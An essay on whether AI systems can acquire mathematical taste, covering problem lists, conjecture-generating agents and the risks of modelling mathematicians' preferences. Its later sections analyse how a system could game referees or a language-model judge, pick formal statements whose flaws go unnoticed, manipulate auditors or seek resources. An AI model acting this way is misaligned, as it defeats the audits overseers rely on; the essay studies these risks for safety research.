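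Someone who answers a precisely stated question needs no opinion about whether it is interesting. A prover given a statement in Lean also needs no information about the person who asked, but a prover given one in ordinary language has to work out what that person meant. For example, someone might ask whether x³ + y³ = z³ has a solution in whole numbers and forget to exclude zero. The answer 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is correct, and a proof checker would accept it, but the person wanted to know about nonzero solutions. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

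### Lists as stored taste

Paul Erdős posed questions throughout his career, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects these "Erdős problems" on a website. He had catalogued nearly 1,000 by August 2025. According to Quanta Magazine, some were ambiguous, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. An AI that takes a problem from the site therefore relies on Erdős's judgment that the question was worth asking and, if it was ambiguous, on Bloom's judgment about what Erdős meant.

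A mathematician's choice of problem can guide research decades later. Erdős asked in 1946 how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points in the plane. An OpenAI model disproved his conjecture about the answer in May 2026, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof has already led to further work in both fields. Finding the disproof did not require an account of why the question was good, because Erdős had already chosen it.

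The problems on a list are not equally good. A problem may be open because it is hard, or because few people have tried it. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, the status of 111 Erdős problems changed from open to solved, in some cases because someone found a proof that was already years old.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wanted a better measure, so it asked Bloom for his favourite unsolved Erdős problems among those he considered both significant and difficult. He picked 68, about a tenth of the Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Epoch calls this method "highly subjective". If Bloom is right, appearing on Erdős's list is only a weak sign that a problem is important. When Bloom helped choose problems for another Epoch benchmark, he said every mathematician would wonder why some of the problems were included, but he hoped each would also find some that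 obviously belonged.

Other collections rely on people in the same way. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a related benchmark that sorts open problems into tiers of significance based on the opinions of mathematicians, mainly those on its editorial board. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) cites the Open Problem Garden, a public website, and a list of 100 problems that the mathematician Ben Green has circulated since 2018.

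OpenAI used a less personal criterion for ten results it published in August 2026. Each answered a problem that had been open for at least ten years without progress on the main result. A program could apply this rule by searching old papers, without asking anyone's opinion. The rule still depends on people, because it measures what they failed to do. It also doesn't distinguish between a problem that a hundred specialists tried and failed to solve and one that everybody ignored.

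### Exploring under a fixed score

A program needs less from people when a formula directs its search. FERMAT works this way once its interestingness measure is complete, and so did AM and HR when no user interrupted them. Human preferences shaped all three programs beforehand, but none needs information about people while running. This arrangement is closest to a mathematics-only system, but such programs have mostly stayed within elementary mathematics, while systems that take problems from people have settled famous conjectures.

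Fixed scores work much better for instrumental taste. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. Each model designed experiments for eight open-ended tasks and drew conclusions from the results. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments in every test, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the comparison.

The test scored the models by how far the experiments advanced a goal that was already fixed, so no one had to judge whether the experiments were elegant or important. An equivalent test for mathematics could give a prover a theorem and measure how much computing it uses on failed approaches.

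People selected the eight tasks, so the test does not measure the ability to choose goals. A model that excelled at them might still be unable to identify a ninth task worth adding.

### Conjectures from language models

Some newer agents propose the problems as well. *Moonshine* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) presents an agent whose main purpose is to generate conjectures. The paper's example begins with the Jacobian conjecture, from a 1939 paper by Ott-Heinrich Keller. The Jacobian determinant describes how a map stretches space near a point. Where it isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture is, roughly, that if the determinant of a polynomial map on the complex numbers is never zero, then the map sends no two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

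Moonshine carried the idea over to simple neural networks of the form

F(x) = Aσ(Bx + c)

The input x is a list of n numbers. B and c turn it into N numbers, σ squeezes each one between 0 and 1, and A combines them into n outputs. Moonshine's Neural Jacobian Conjecture is that if the Jacobian determinant of such a network is positive everywhere, no two inputs give the same output.

The case N = n is easy, because A, σ and B each send different inputs to different outputs. The case N = n + 1 is harder. If two inputs had the same final output, the N numbers that σ produces for them would differ only along one fixed direction. A certain quantity would then have to return to its starting value along the line from one set of numbers to the other. But the slope of that quantity is zero only where the Jacobian determinant is zero, and the determinant is never zero, so the quantity always rises or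 always falls and cannot return. Moonshine found one proof of this case with GPT-5.5-pro and another with DeepSeek-V4-pro. For larger N, the argument fails because there are at least two independent directions, and Chen and Jiang leave the conjecture open.

Moonshine's developers describe its conjecture as independently meaningful and argue that even a disproof would clarify when a local property guarantees a global one. But they are judging their own system's work, and they report neither an outside evaluation nor a separate language-model judge that compared the conjecture with alternatives. Moonshine proposed the conjecture and proved part of it, but there is no independent evidence that it chose well by the ten criteria.

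There is also a mathematical reason to be cautious about the conjecture. By a standard theorem, networks of this form with enough hidden units can approximate any smooth map and its rates of change as closely as desired on a bounded region. Some smooth maps have a positive Jacobian determinant throughout a disc and still send two points in it to the same place, so some wide networks do this too. The conjecture can be true only if requiring a positive determinant everywhere, even far outside the disc, excludes all these networks. The two proved cases cover only the narrowest networks, so they are weak evidence about wide ones.

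Moonshine seems to have borrowed much of its taste from mathematicians. They had already identified the Jacobian conjecture as important, and a new conjecture with the same form can look important because of the resemblance. Analogies of this kind have often helped mathematicians too, but the reasons for caring about the original question may not apply to the new one. Moonshine also inherits an extensive model of humans from the language models it uses.

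*MECA* (2026) describes an agent that starts from a broad research direction and narrows it to a conjecture with explicit objects and assumptions. The agent develops each statement together with the mechanisms that might make it true or false. This should help it avoid conjectures that are vague or have quick counterexamples, but whoever supplies the research direction has already made part of the choice.

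*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) presents HypothesiX, an agent designed to emulate mathematical intuition. The paper also discusses the Birch test, a counterpart to the Turing test that the number theorist Bryan Birch proposed for deciding whether a machine-assisted discovery is significant. The test requires, among other things, that the discovery reveal a concrete mathematical structure. The paper also tries to quantify how far a conjecture is from trivial. A reliable measure of this would filter out obvious statements but could still pass difficult ones that nobody wants, such as long, patternless formulas.

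### Results that people have no time to read

Choosing problems well doesn't guarantee that anyone will benefit from the answers. *Scientific American* expected mathematicians to need months to understand the October papers and find out whether they contained new ideas or mostly recombined old ones (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

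The mathematician Daniel Litt titled a February 2026 essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*. The library in Jorge Luis Borges's story holds every possible book of a certain length, and its librarians search in vain for the few that make sense. A reader with a few free hours also has to choose which of OpenAI's 722 papers to open, and a proof checker cannot help with that. The comparison is imperfect, because the papers are not random text and many have machine-checked proofs.

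OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked for years toward a proof. She found the paper containing the model's proof so badly written that she could not read it without AI help.

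One of Moshkovitz's complaints was that the paper used earlier results without explaining why they applied despite known impossibility results. A proof can be complete without that explanation, since the impossibility results do not apply if the argument is valid, but a specialist who remembers them will suspect a mistake. To write for specialists, a system has to predict what they know and what they will doubt. Moshkovitz got some of what she needed by asking another AI model, Astra, to state clearly what one component achieves. Astra assembled its answer from claims throughout the paper.

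She also described the paper's central construction, a new way of encoding information, as "alien". She suspected another proof might use an older code, which she called natural. If she is right, the model's definition was good enough to prove the theorem but may not be the one mathematicians keep. The model only had to satisfy a proof checker, but people will also want a construction they can understand and reuse.

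People have started sorting the results for one another. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, picks out 103 of the 372 groups for readers interested in theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic and related subjects. Those groups still contain 188 papers. *What the Machine Invented* searches the release for ideas that mathematicians could reuse elsewhere. Its author used GPT-6 to help review the mathematics and revise the draft.

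AI systems also rank open problems. Leech and colleagues report that the release included solutions to 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. This ranking probably reflects fame as well as importance, since the models learned about the problems from what people had written. Even an important question would be unlikely to appear on it if nobody had written about it.

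Human judgments can also change quickly. One October paper proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody could exclude zeros from any strip of constant width. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that a person who had done this would instantly receive a Fields Medal. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Just over six weeks later, Alpöge released the proof of the full hypothesis, which places all the nontrivial zeros at real part 1/2. The October theorem was still true, but it was no longer the strongest known result. A system that recommends papers has to track such changes, though it could infer this one from the mathematics without knowing anyone's opinions.

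### Who should choose, and whether people will keep choosing

Some mathematicians object to companies deciding which open problems to work on. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release and said mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson replied that anyone may try a mathematical problem, and imagined Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked him to prove his strange identities. He also thinks a ban would be unenforceable once ordinary subscribers have models this capable.

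In one sense, mathematicians had asked for the work by posing the questions. But open problems also give people something to do, and searching for a solution can teach them more than the answer does. Thurston's colleagues stopped working on foliations because they thought he would leave them nothing to prove. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* raises the same concern on a larger scale by asking whether it is ethical to use AI to solve a substantial proportion of a field's open problems. A system without a model of mathematicians could not take the effect on them into account, because that effect is not a fact about the theorems.

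More than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. An independent advisory group that OpenAI helped assemble, which includes Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, then asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. According to TechSpot, OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but rejected this request, arguing that it needs such tests to develop better tools for science. OpenAI decided which of the questions written by mathematicians its model would try, and when.

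These disputes are about who should choose. Mathematicians also disagree about whether people will remain better at choosing. Moshkovitz can imagine a "heavenly" future for people with vision and creative ideas, in which AI helps check those ideas and carry them out. Venkatesh's work gives a deeper reason to expect a lasting role for people, since he traces the questions mathematicians ask to human volition and not to the axioms. On his view, a machine that asked different questions would not necessarily be mistaken, but it would be doing mathematics for reasons other than ours.

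Barkeshli and colleagues expect AI systems to discover mathematics very soon, and they include taste among the abilities these systems will need. Aaronson wants human understanding to stay at the centre of mathematics, but he acknowledges that people could hand over understanding and applying new ideas to AI too. The combinatorics benchmark gives a reason not to assume that machines will stop short of this. Its creators thought a tendency toward unoriginal thinking held models back, but within months OpenAI's internal models had solved ten of its problems.

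That forecast was about solving problems, and there is much less evidence that machines can choose them well. Moonshine's example is a single conjecture, which its developers judged themselves, and language models' ratings of how interesting problems are agree least with people's on problems that language models wrote. Machines may quickly get better at choosing problems, as they did at solving them, but progress will be harder to recognise because it may take decades to see that a question was good, whereas a proof checker can confirm a solution in hours.

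People could still choose which problems to work on even if a machine had excellent taste. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that formal mathematics grows so fast that AI systems will also run into limits on computation, and that people will always have unexplored directions left. Mathematicians could then keep asking the questions they like, even if a machine rated those questions poorly. But they would have less control over which questions receive most of the world's computing power, because that depends on the companies that own it.

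## What a model of mathematical taste reveals about people, and the risk it adds

People reveal their preferences through their choices, even when they do not mean to. A system that learns mathematical taste from the theorems people have chosen to prove therefore learns something about those people. Whether this is dangerous depends on what else the system can infer from those choices and what it can do with that information.

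### What an intact vase reveals

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues worked out this kind of inference for a household robot in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its way. The robot sees that the vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she did not care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that she does care and goes around it.

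To make this precise, the robot describes each state s of the room by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that Alice receives a reward θ · f(s) in each state, where θ contains one weight per feature. The robot does not know θ, but it assumes that Alice is more likely to take an action the better it is for her:

π(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is roughly the total reward Alice can expect if she takes action a in state s, and the sum covers all her possible actions a′. She picks almost at random between two actions that are about equally good, but nearly always takes the better one if the difference is large.

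The robot did not see what Alice did, so it considers every history τ that could have led to the present state s₀ and adds up their probabilities. It then chooses the weights that make the present state most probable:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

θ* = arg max over θ of ln p(s₀ | θ)

Suppose Alice crossed the room once, and going over the vase instead of around it would have saved her time worth 2 points. If she does not mind broken vases, the probability that she took the detour is 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or 0.12. If avoiding a broken vase is worth 5 points to her, the short route is 3 points worse than the detour, and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻³), or 0.95. An intact vase is therefore eight times as probable if she cares. A robot that started with equal probabilities for the two cases would be 89% sure that she cares after seeing the vase intact.

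The method can fail. In one test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whatever she thought of it, so the robot learned nothing about her opinion and broke the vase. In another, the robot saw two apples in a basket and correctly inferred that Alice wanted to harvest apples. But when it assumed she had been working for 100 steps, it concluded that she cared little about apples, since she could have picked many more. Shah and colleagues also had to write the features by hand and tell the robot how the room worked. Without that knowledge, the robot could not have worked out which features of the room people had caused.

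### A library as evidence about its authors

A library of theorems resembles Alice's room because people have arranged it to suit themselves. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) simplifies the inference by treating the state the robot observes as a choice from a set of possible states. On this view, Mathlib is a choice from all the libraries its contributors could have written with the same effort. Someone who knew the alternatives could ask which preferences make the actual library most probable. Gangloff does something similar with individual theorems, where the alternatives are the theorems that nobody singled out.

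Inferring mathematicians' taste can fail in ways similar to the robot's failures. If a library contains nothing about a topic, its contributors may find the topic dull, or they may never have come across it. Ten theorems in a field suggest keen interest if the field is a year old, but indifference if it is a century old. It is also hard to separate what people wanted from what had to be true. Shah and colleagues point out that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, although they did not put it there. Similarly, mathematicians like unique factorisation, but whole numbers have that property regardless of anyone's preferences.

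A library carries information only about the preferences and abilities that affected its contents. Alice's room would look the same whether or not she liked jazz, so the robot cannot learn her taste in music from it. Mathlib would probably look much the same if its contributors were far vainer or less trusting.

Still, a capable system could infer more from mathematics alone than a preference for certain theorems. It might conclude that a mathematical library had authors, and infer some of their traits. An encyclopedia of integer sequences that gives special attention to 1111 and 2222 suggests that its authors count in tens. Short definitions nested hundreds of layers deep suggest that the people who wrote them can hold only a few things in mind at once.

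A system can also learn preferences without being told to look for them. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, trained agents by trial and error in an environment with simulated humans. A classifier could then predict from the agents' networks whether those humans' preferences were satisfied, and it did so better than a classifier given only the raw state of the environment, which had an AUROC of 0.8. Wichers also gives evidence that an agent would not learn human preferences in an environment without real or simulated humans. By that standard, a system that trains on Mathlib learns in an environment that people made, while Minimo trains on its own output, which is close to an environment without people.

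### What a model of taste can hold

Models of taste range from a short list of weights to a general language model. The sizes in this table are illustrative upper limits, not measurements.

| What the model holds | Most it could store | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| 15 structural weights | 240 bits | Which features of a theorem people favour |
| The canon, here the 414 theorems on Mathlib's curated lists | About 4,400 bits | Which results people teach and celebrate |
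| Separate weights for each of 500 authors | 120,000 bits | How individuals differ |
| A language-model judge with 32 billion parameters | About 5 × 10¹¹ bits | Potentially anything people have written down |

The calculations assume 16 bits per number, so the 15 weights hold at most 240 bits. A system that already has the library could specify the canon with 4,400 bits, which is enough to pick out any 414 of the 237,115 theorems in Gangloff's analysis. The judge could store about two billion times as much as the 15 weights.

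The judge is also an explicit model of people, because it is prompted to predict mathematicians' opinions. The 15 weights summarise past opinions, but a program can apply most of them without using a language model.

A model's size limits how much information it can contain about people, but what it does contain depends on where its parameters came from. A network with 32 billion random parameters has the same capacity as the judge but contains nothing about anyone. The 15 weights take up only 240 bits, but that is enough for 30 characters of text, which could be a person's name and telephone number. They contain nothing of the kind because the fitting procedure sets them from the features of theorems.

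The harm that a piece of information can do also depends on what other information the system has. "This referee never reads appendices" takes only a few bits to store if the system already has the concepts of a referee and an appendix. A language model could use this fact immediately, while a system trained only on formal proofs couldn't use it at all.

### How recognisable authors are

If a system learned the taste of individual authors, it might recognise them. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave language models the title and abstract of a scientific paper along with five possible authors. The papers came from many fields and appeared after the models' training data ended. The best model ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers, tested on machine-learning papers, did so 11% of the time.

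The comparison with people makes the model look better than it is. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the researchers did worse than that, so they are a poor baseline. The model did about twice as well as chance.

Gloire and Mitra attribute the model's success to stable patterns in how researchers frame problems, but their results give this explanation only limited support. They also took the smallest group of candidates that together received at least half of the model's total probability, and checked whether it included the true author. In the table below, the chance of including the author at random is the average group size divided by five.

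| Where the other four candidates came from | Average group size | Chance at random | Group included the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fields | 1.82 | 36% | 84.1% |
| Similar work, found with Semantic Scholar | 1.95 | 39% | 61.6% |
| Similar work, found with OpenAlex | 2.78 | 56% | 51.5% |

Gloire and Mitra consider the OpenAlex candidates the most closely matched. With these candidates, the groups included the true author no more often than random groups of the same size would have. The model seems to have relied mostly on what people work on, and the evidence that it detected a personal way of framing problems is weak. Gangloff's finding that authors have stable but small preferences about which theorems to highlight is consistent with this, because such preferences would help little in picking one person out of a field.

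Writing style can identify people more reliably. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested an agent that combines statistics about style with a language model's reasoning. It attributed news articles to their authors with high accuracy, particularly when it could use a database. But formal libraries contain little prose, and formal proofs are a kind of computer code. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) finds that attribution often fails on short snippets, which look nearly the same whoever writes them, and on code by people with similar styles. Most elements of Mathlib are short, and its contributors write it together.

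Developers could make authors even harder to recognize. Zhang and Zhang found that rewriting an article, guided by the agent's own reasoning, made its author harder to identify while preserving its meaning. Developers could similarly convert every proof to a standard form before training, which would hide how each author writes but not which theorems they chose to prove.

Even a system that sorted proofs perfectly by author would have only anonymous groups. It might learn that whoever wrote the fourth group likes sharp estimates, but it would need names or other text to identify that person.

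### Removing people from the training data

Developers can make a model ignorant of a subject by filtering its training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved its useful abilities.

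In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medicine and keep biology, a closely related subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. An ordinary model could predict medical text equally well with about 1/7,000 of the training computation, compared with about 1/30 when they filtered whole documents. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

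How long the ignorance lasts depends on how hard someone tries to reverse it. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), models with 6.9 billion parameters resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing even that filter would cost under $100. In their own experiments, they filtered viruses out of the training data for protein models, then restored the largest model's lost performance for $47 to $79.

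Developers can also actively suppress a subject during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained on filtered data without those steps.

These tests measure how well a model resists an outsider's attempts to restore the missing knowledge. The developer of a mathematics-only system worries instead that the system will learn about people in the course of its work. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt. A mathematics-only system that took requests in English, or read the introductions of papers, could learn about people in the same way.

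Information about people is also harder to filter out than medical information. Medical text has a recognisable vocabulary, but information about people occurs in nearly everything they write. Mathematicians include some in a paper whenever they call a result surprising or thank a colleague. Small amounts can be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from occasional phrases in English documents.

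A formal library without comments or names avoids most of this, but its selection of theorems still reflects what people value. Filtering out that information would mean removing the selection itself, which is the evidence a system could learn taste from. Rathi and Radford could keep biology and discard medicine because the two subjects are largely separable, but the information developers want to keep about mathematical taste is itself information about people. Developers could more realistically try to keep people's preferences about theorems and remove everything else about their psychology. The filtering experiments make this look possible, but they tested medicine, weapons and viruses, which are much easier to delimit.

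### Audits by people the system can predict

*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, begins its list of dangers with the loss of independent audits. Its example is an AI that designs a city's transport system. People test the AI on invented cities and approve of the results. If the AI knows nothing about people, their approval is good evidence, because the AI could have earned it only by knowing about transport. If the AI can predict what people will approve of, it may have found designs that merely look good. The paper compares this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

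A model of mathematical taste is a model of the auditors, so the argument applies directly. Suppose a system produces 1,000 theorems, of which 100 are important. Referees admire 90 of the important ones and, by mistake, 45 of the other 900, so two thirds of the theorems they admire are important. If the system learns to choose and present its theorems so that referees also admire half of the 900 unimportant ones, that share falls to one in six (90 of 540), even though the referees are as careful as before.

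Bringing in mathematicians whose choices the system was not trained on helps only if their taste differs from the taste it learned. The groups that Gangloff studied in Mathlib largely share one taste, so a new auditor is likely to have the same blind spots as the old ones.

A proof checker provides a much more independent audit because its result doesn't depend on anyone's approval. A false proof will fail however well the system understands referees, unless the checker has a bug. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry therefore barely applies to correctness, which gives mathematics an unusual advantage over transport planning.

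The checker verifies only that the formal statement has been proved, though, not that it matches the intended conjecture. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. A system might instead prove that, for every N, there is a number p greater than N such that if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime. This is trivial, because any p that is not prime satisfies the condition, and Lean would accept a very short proof. A careful specialist would notice the mistake in a one-line statement. It would be harder to notice in a definition several layers down, and a system that could predict where readers stop checking could also predict where such a mistake would go unnoticed.

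People can guard against this by writing the formal statement in advance, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. They cannot do that for a conjecture the system invents, which is where it most needs its own taste. Comparing the formal statement with an explanation in words would help, but if the system also wrote the explanation, the auditor would be relying on the system for both.

No checker can confirm that a theorem is important. The closest substitute is to count how many other proofs the theorem shortens, and a system cannot raise that count by impressing people.

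Avoiding human models would not make audits fully independent. If developers reject a system's strange results and adjust it until they like its output, they are selecting for results that please them. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this but consider the pressure weaker than when a system optimises for approval directly, because people make such adjustments much less often. A team that tunes an interestingness measure by reading its highest-ranked theorems exerts the same kind of pressure.

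### From admiration to manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant also warn that a good psychological model would help a system hide its activities, find loopholes that people overlook, or manipulate people. They think a small design change would be enough to turn a system that models people accurately into one that uses the model to manipulate them.

One can object that knowing what referees admire is far from knowing how to deceive them, and this is convincing if the model is only a short list of weights. The weights show that mathematicians favour long, deep proofs of short statements, but not whom referees trust or when they stop reading. Padding a proof with pointless lemmas would raise its score, but probably wouldn't fool a mathematician who looked at the proof.

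The objection becomes weaker as the model becomes more accurate. People sometimes judge theorems wrongly, so a model that predicted all their judgments would also have to predict their mistakes. For example, pure mathematicians rated a proof as more beautiful when Inglis and Aberdein told them it came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. This is a fact about how to influence mathematicians, not about the proof. Gangloff's structural features cannot represent it, because none of them describes a proof's reputation. A language model can represent it, and may have been trained on the study.

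If developers train a system to earn high ratings from a language-model judge, it will tend to find whatever raises the ratings, including the judge's errors, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. People can catch the results of errors they wouldn't make themselves, but they will be fooled by whatever exploits the errors they share with the judge. So a more faithful model of mathematicians gives them better guidance but makes it harder for them to notice when that guidance is wrong.

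The choice of training data can reduce this risk. Someone who rates a problem after a minute's thought is partly recording a first impression, whereas a Mathlib contributor who lists a file's main results usually knows the proofs well. A model trained only on considered judgments like the contributor's should contain less information about what impresses people at first sight.

The risk also depends on what the system can output. A system that returns only formal statements and proofs has few opportunities for flattery or misleading emphasis. One that also writes the paper's introduction can exaggerate the theorem's importance, leave out an easy proof that shows it is trivial, or mention the reader's favourite conjecture. Developers could have people or a separate program write the explanations, though the results might then be harder to understand.

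A model of mathematical taste carries less of the other risks that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. They imagine a bug that reverses the sign of a system's goal, which could be catastrophic if the system is meant to satisfy human values. A system with its taste in theorems reversed would just produce dull mathematics. They also worry that other actors could make threats against a system that cares about human values, but a system that prefers deep proofs gives them little to threaten. Finally, they suggest that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might behave like an agent with its own aims. A taste model with only fifteen weights raises neither problem. If a general language model raises them, it does so on any task, not just when judging theorems.

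### Garrabrant, Shah and where to draw the line

Scott Garrabrant later debated whether avoiding human models is a good plan with Rohin Shah, who was first author on the vase paper. By then, Garrabrant thought the best argument for avoiding them was one his essay with Kumar had left out. With enough work, people might learn to look inside a system and tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people. But Garrabrant doubted they could ever tell whether a very capable system was thinking about people in order to help them or to manipulate them. If he is right, it would be safer to forbid all thinking about people than to try to allow only the helpful kind.

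Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people train it. An AI that sells things has to learn a lot about people, but one that people train to do physics doesn't have to. He agreed that it makes sense to steer AI towards tasks like physics and engineering.

Garrabrant replied that it also matters what people give feedback on. If they judge only a system's results, such as whether a bridge stands, the feedback can be nearly independent of who they are. If they also judge its reasoning, they bring in their own ideas about how to think, and the system learns those too. Shah accepted this and said he had not appreciated it before. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted to making up, but would add only about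 1% for sales or marketing, where the task itself already requires so much human information.

A system trained to prove given theorems learns even less about people than one trained on physics, because a proof checker can supply all the feedback on its results. It learns about people only from the choice of problems. If mathematicians also rate how natural or elegant each step is, it learns more about how they think.

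Choosing theorems is different. When the test of a good choice is whether mathematicians approve of it, feedback on results is also feedback about people. By Shah's criterion, evaluative taste is therefore closer to marketing than theorem proving is, though it requires much narrower knowledge of people than marketing does. A system could avoid such feedback only with a test that does not depend on approval.

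Learned taste also removes the clear line that Garrabrant wanted, because a system that has it would contain some information about people by design. Inspectors could no longer treat every sign of such information as a warning. They would have to distinguish a system that predicts what mathematicians value from one that predicts how to persuade them, and the two may look alike inside a large network.

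With an explicit formula, developers could restore much of the line by keeping its 15 weights in a separate file, outside the network that searches for proofs, and treating any other information about people as a warning sign. The network might still infer something about people from the weights, but inspectors would know exactly what it had been given. Developers could also keep a language-model judge separate, but the proof-searching network might learn a great deal about people from the judge's responses.

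### What giving up oversight would cost

The strongest argument against excluding human models is that people would lose much of their ability to guide the system. Feedback on reasoning lets them correct a bad method before it produces a bad result. A system that must discover how to reason without human examples needs a much larger search, and it may arrive at methods that nobody understands. Garrabrant agreed that this is also a danger, but he was unsure which risk was greater. He wanted researchers to work on both, because they differ in kind and few people were studying systems without human models. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

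Shah also questioned how long ignorance of people would keep a system safe. He thought a system that knew only science might well be the safer choice if it were somewhat more capable than people. But a far more capable system with goals of its own might want resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world. It could then learn about people quickly, and nobody would have trained it to care what they wanted. A model of taste would be a small part of that problem, because such a system could start learning about people without one.

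Giving up feedback on reasoning is less risky in mathematics than it would be elsewhere, because a checker can reject a bad proof however strange the method. The risk is greater when a system chooses what to prove, because if it prefers a definition for reasons nobody understands, people cannot tell whether it has found something deep or is exploiting a flaw in its score.

Developers could keep part of the benefit by reading the system's reasoning without training on what they read. The system would not learn directly from their reactions, although they would still influence it by deciding which versions to keep. They could stop a system that had begun to reason about its referees, but could not use their feedback to teach it better judgment.
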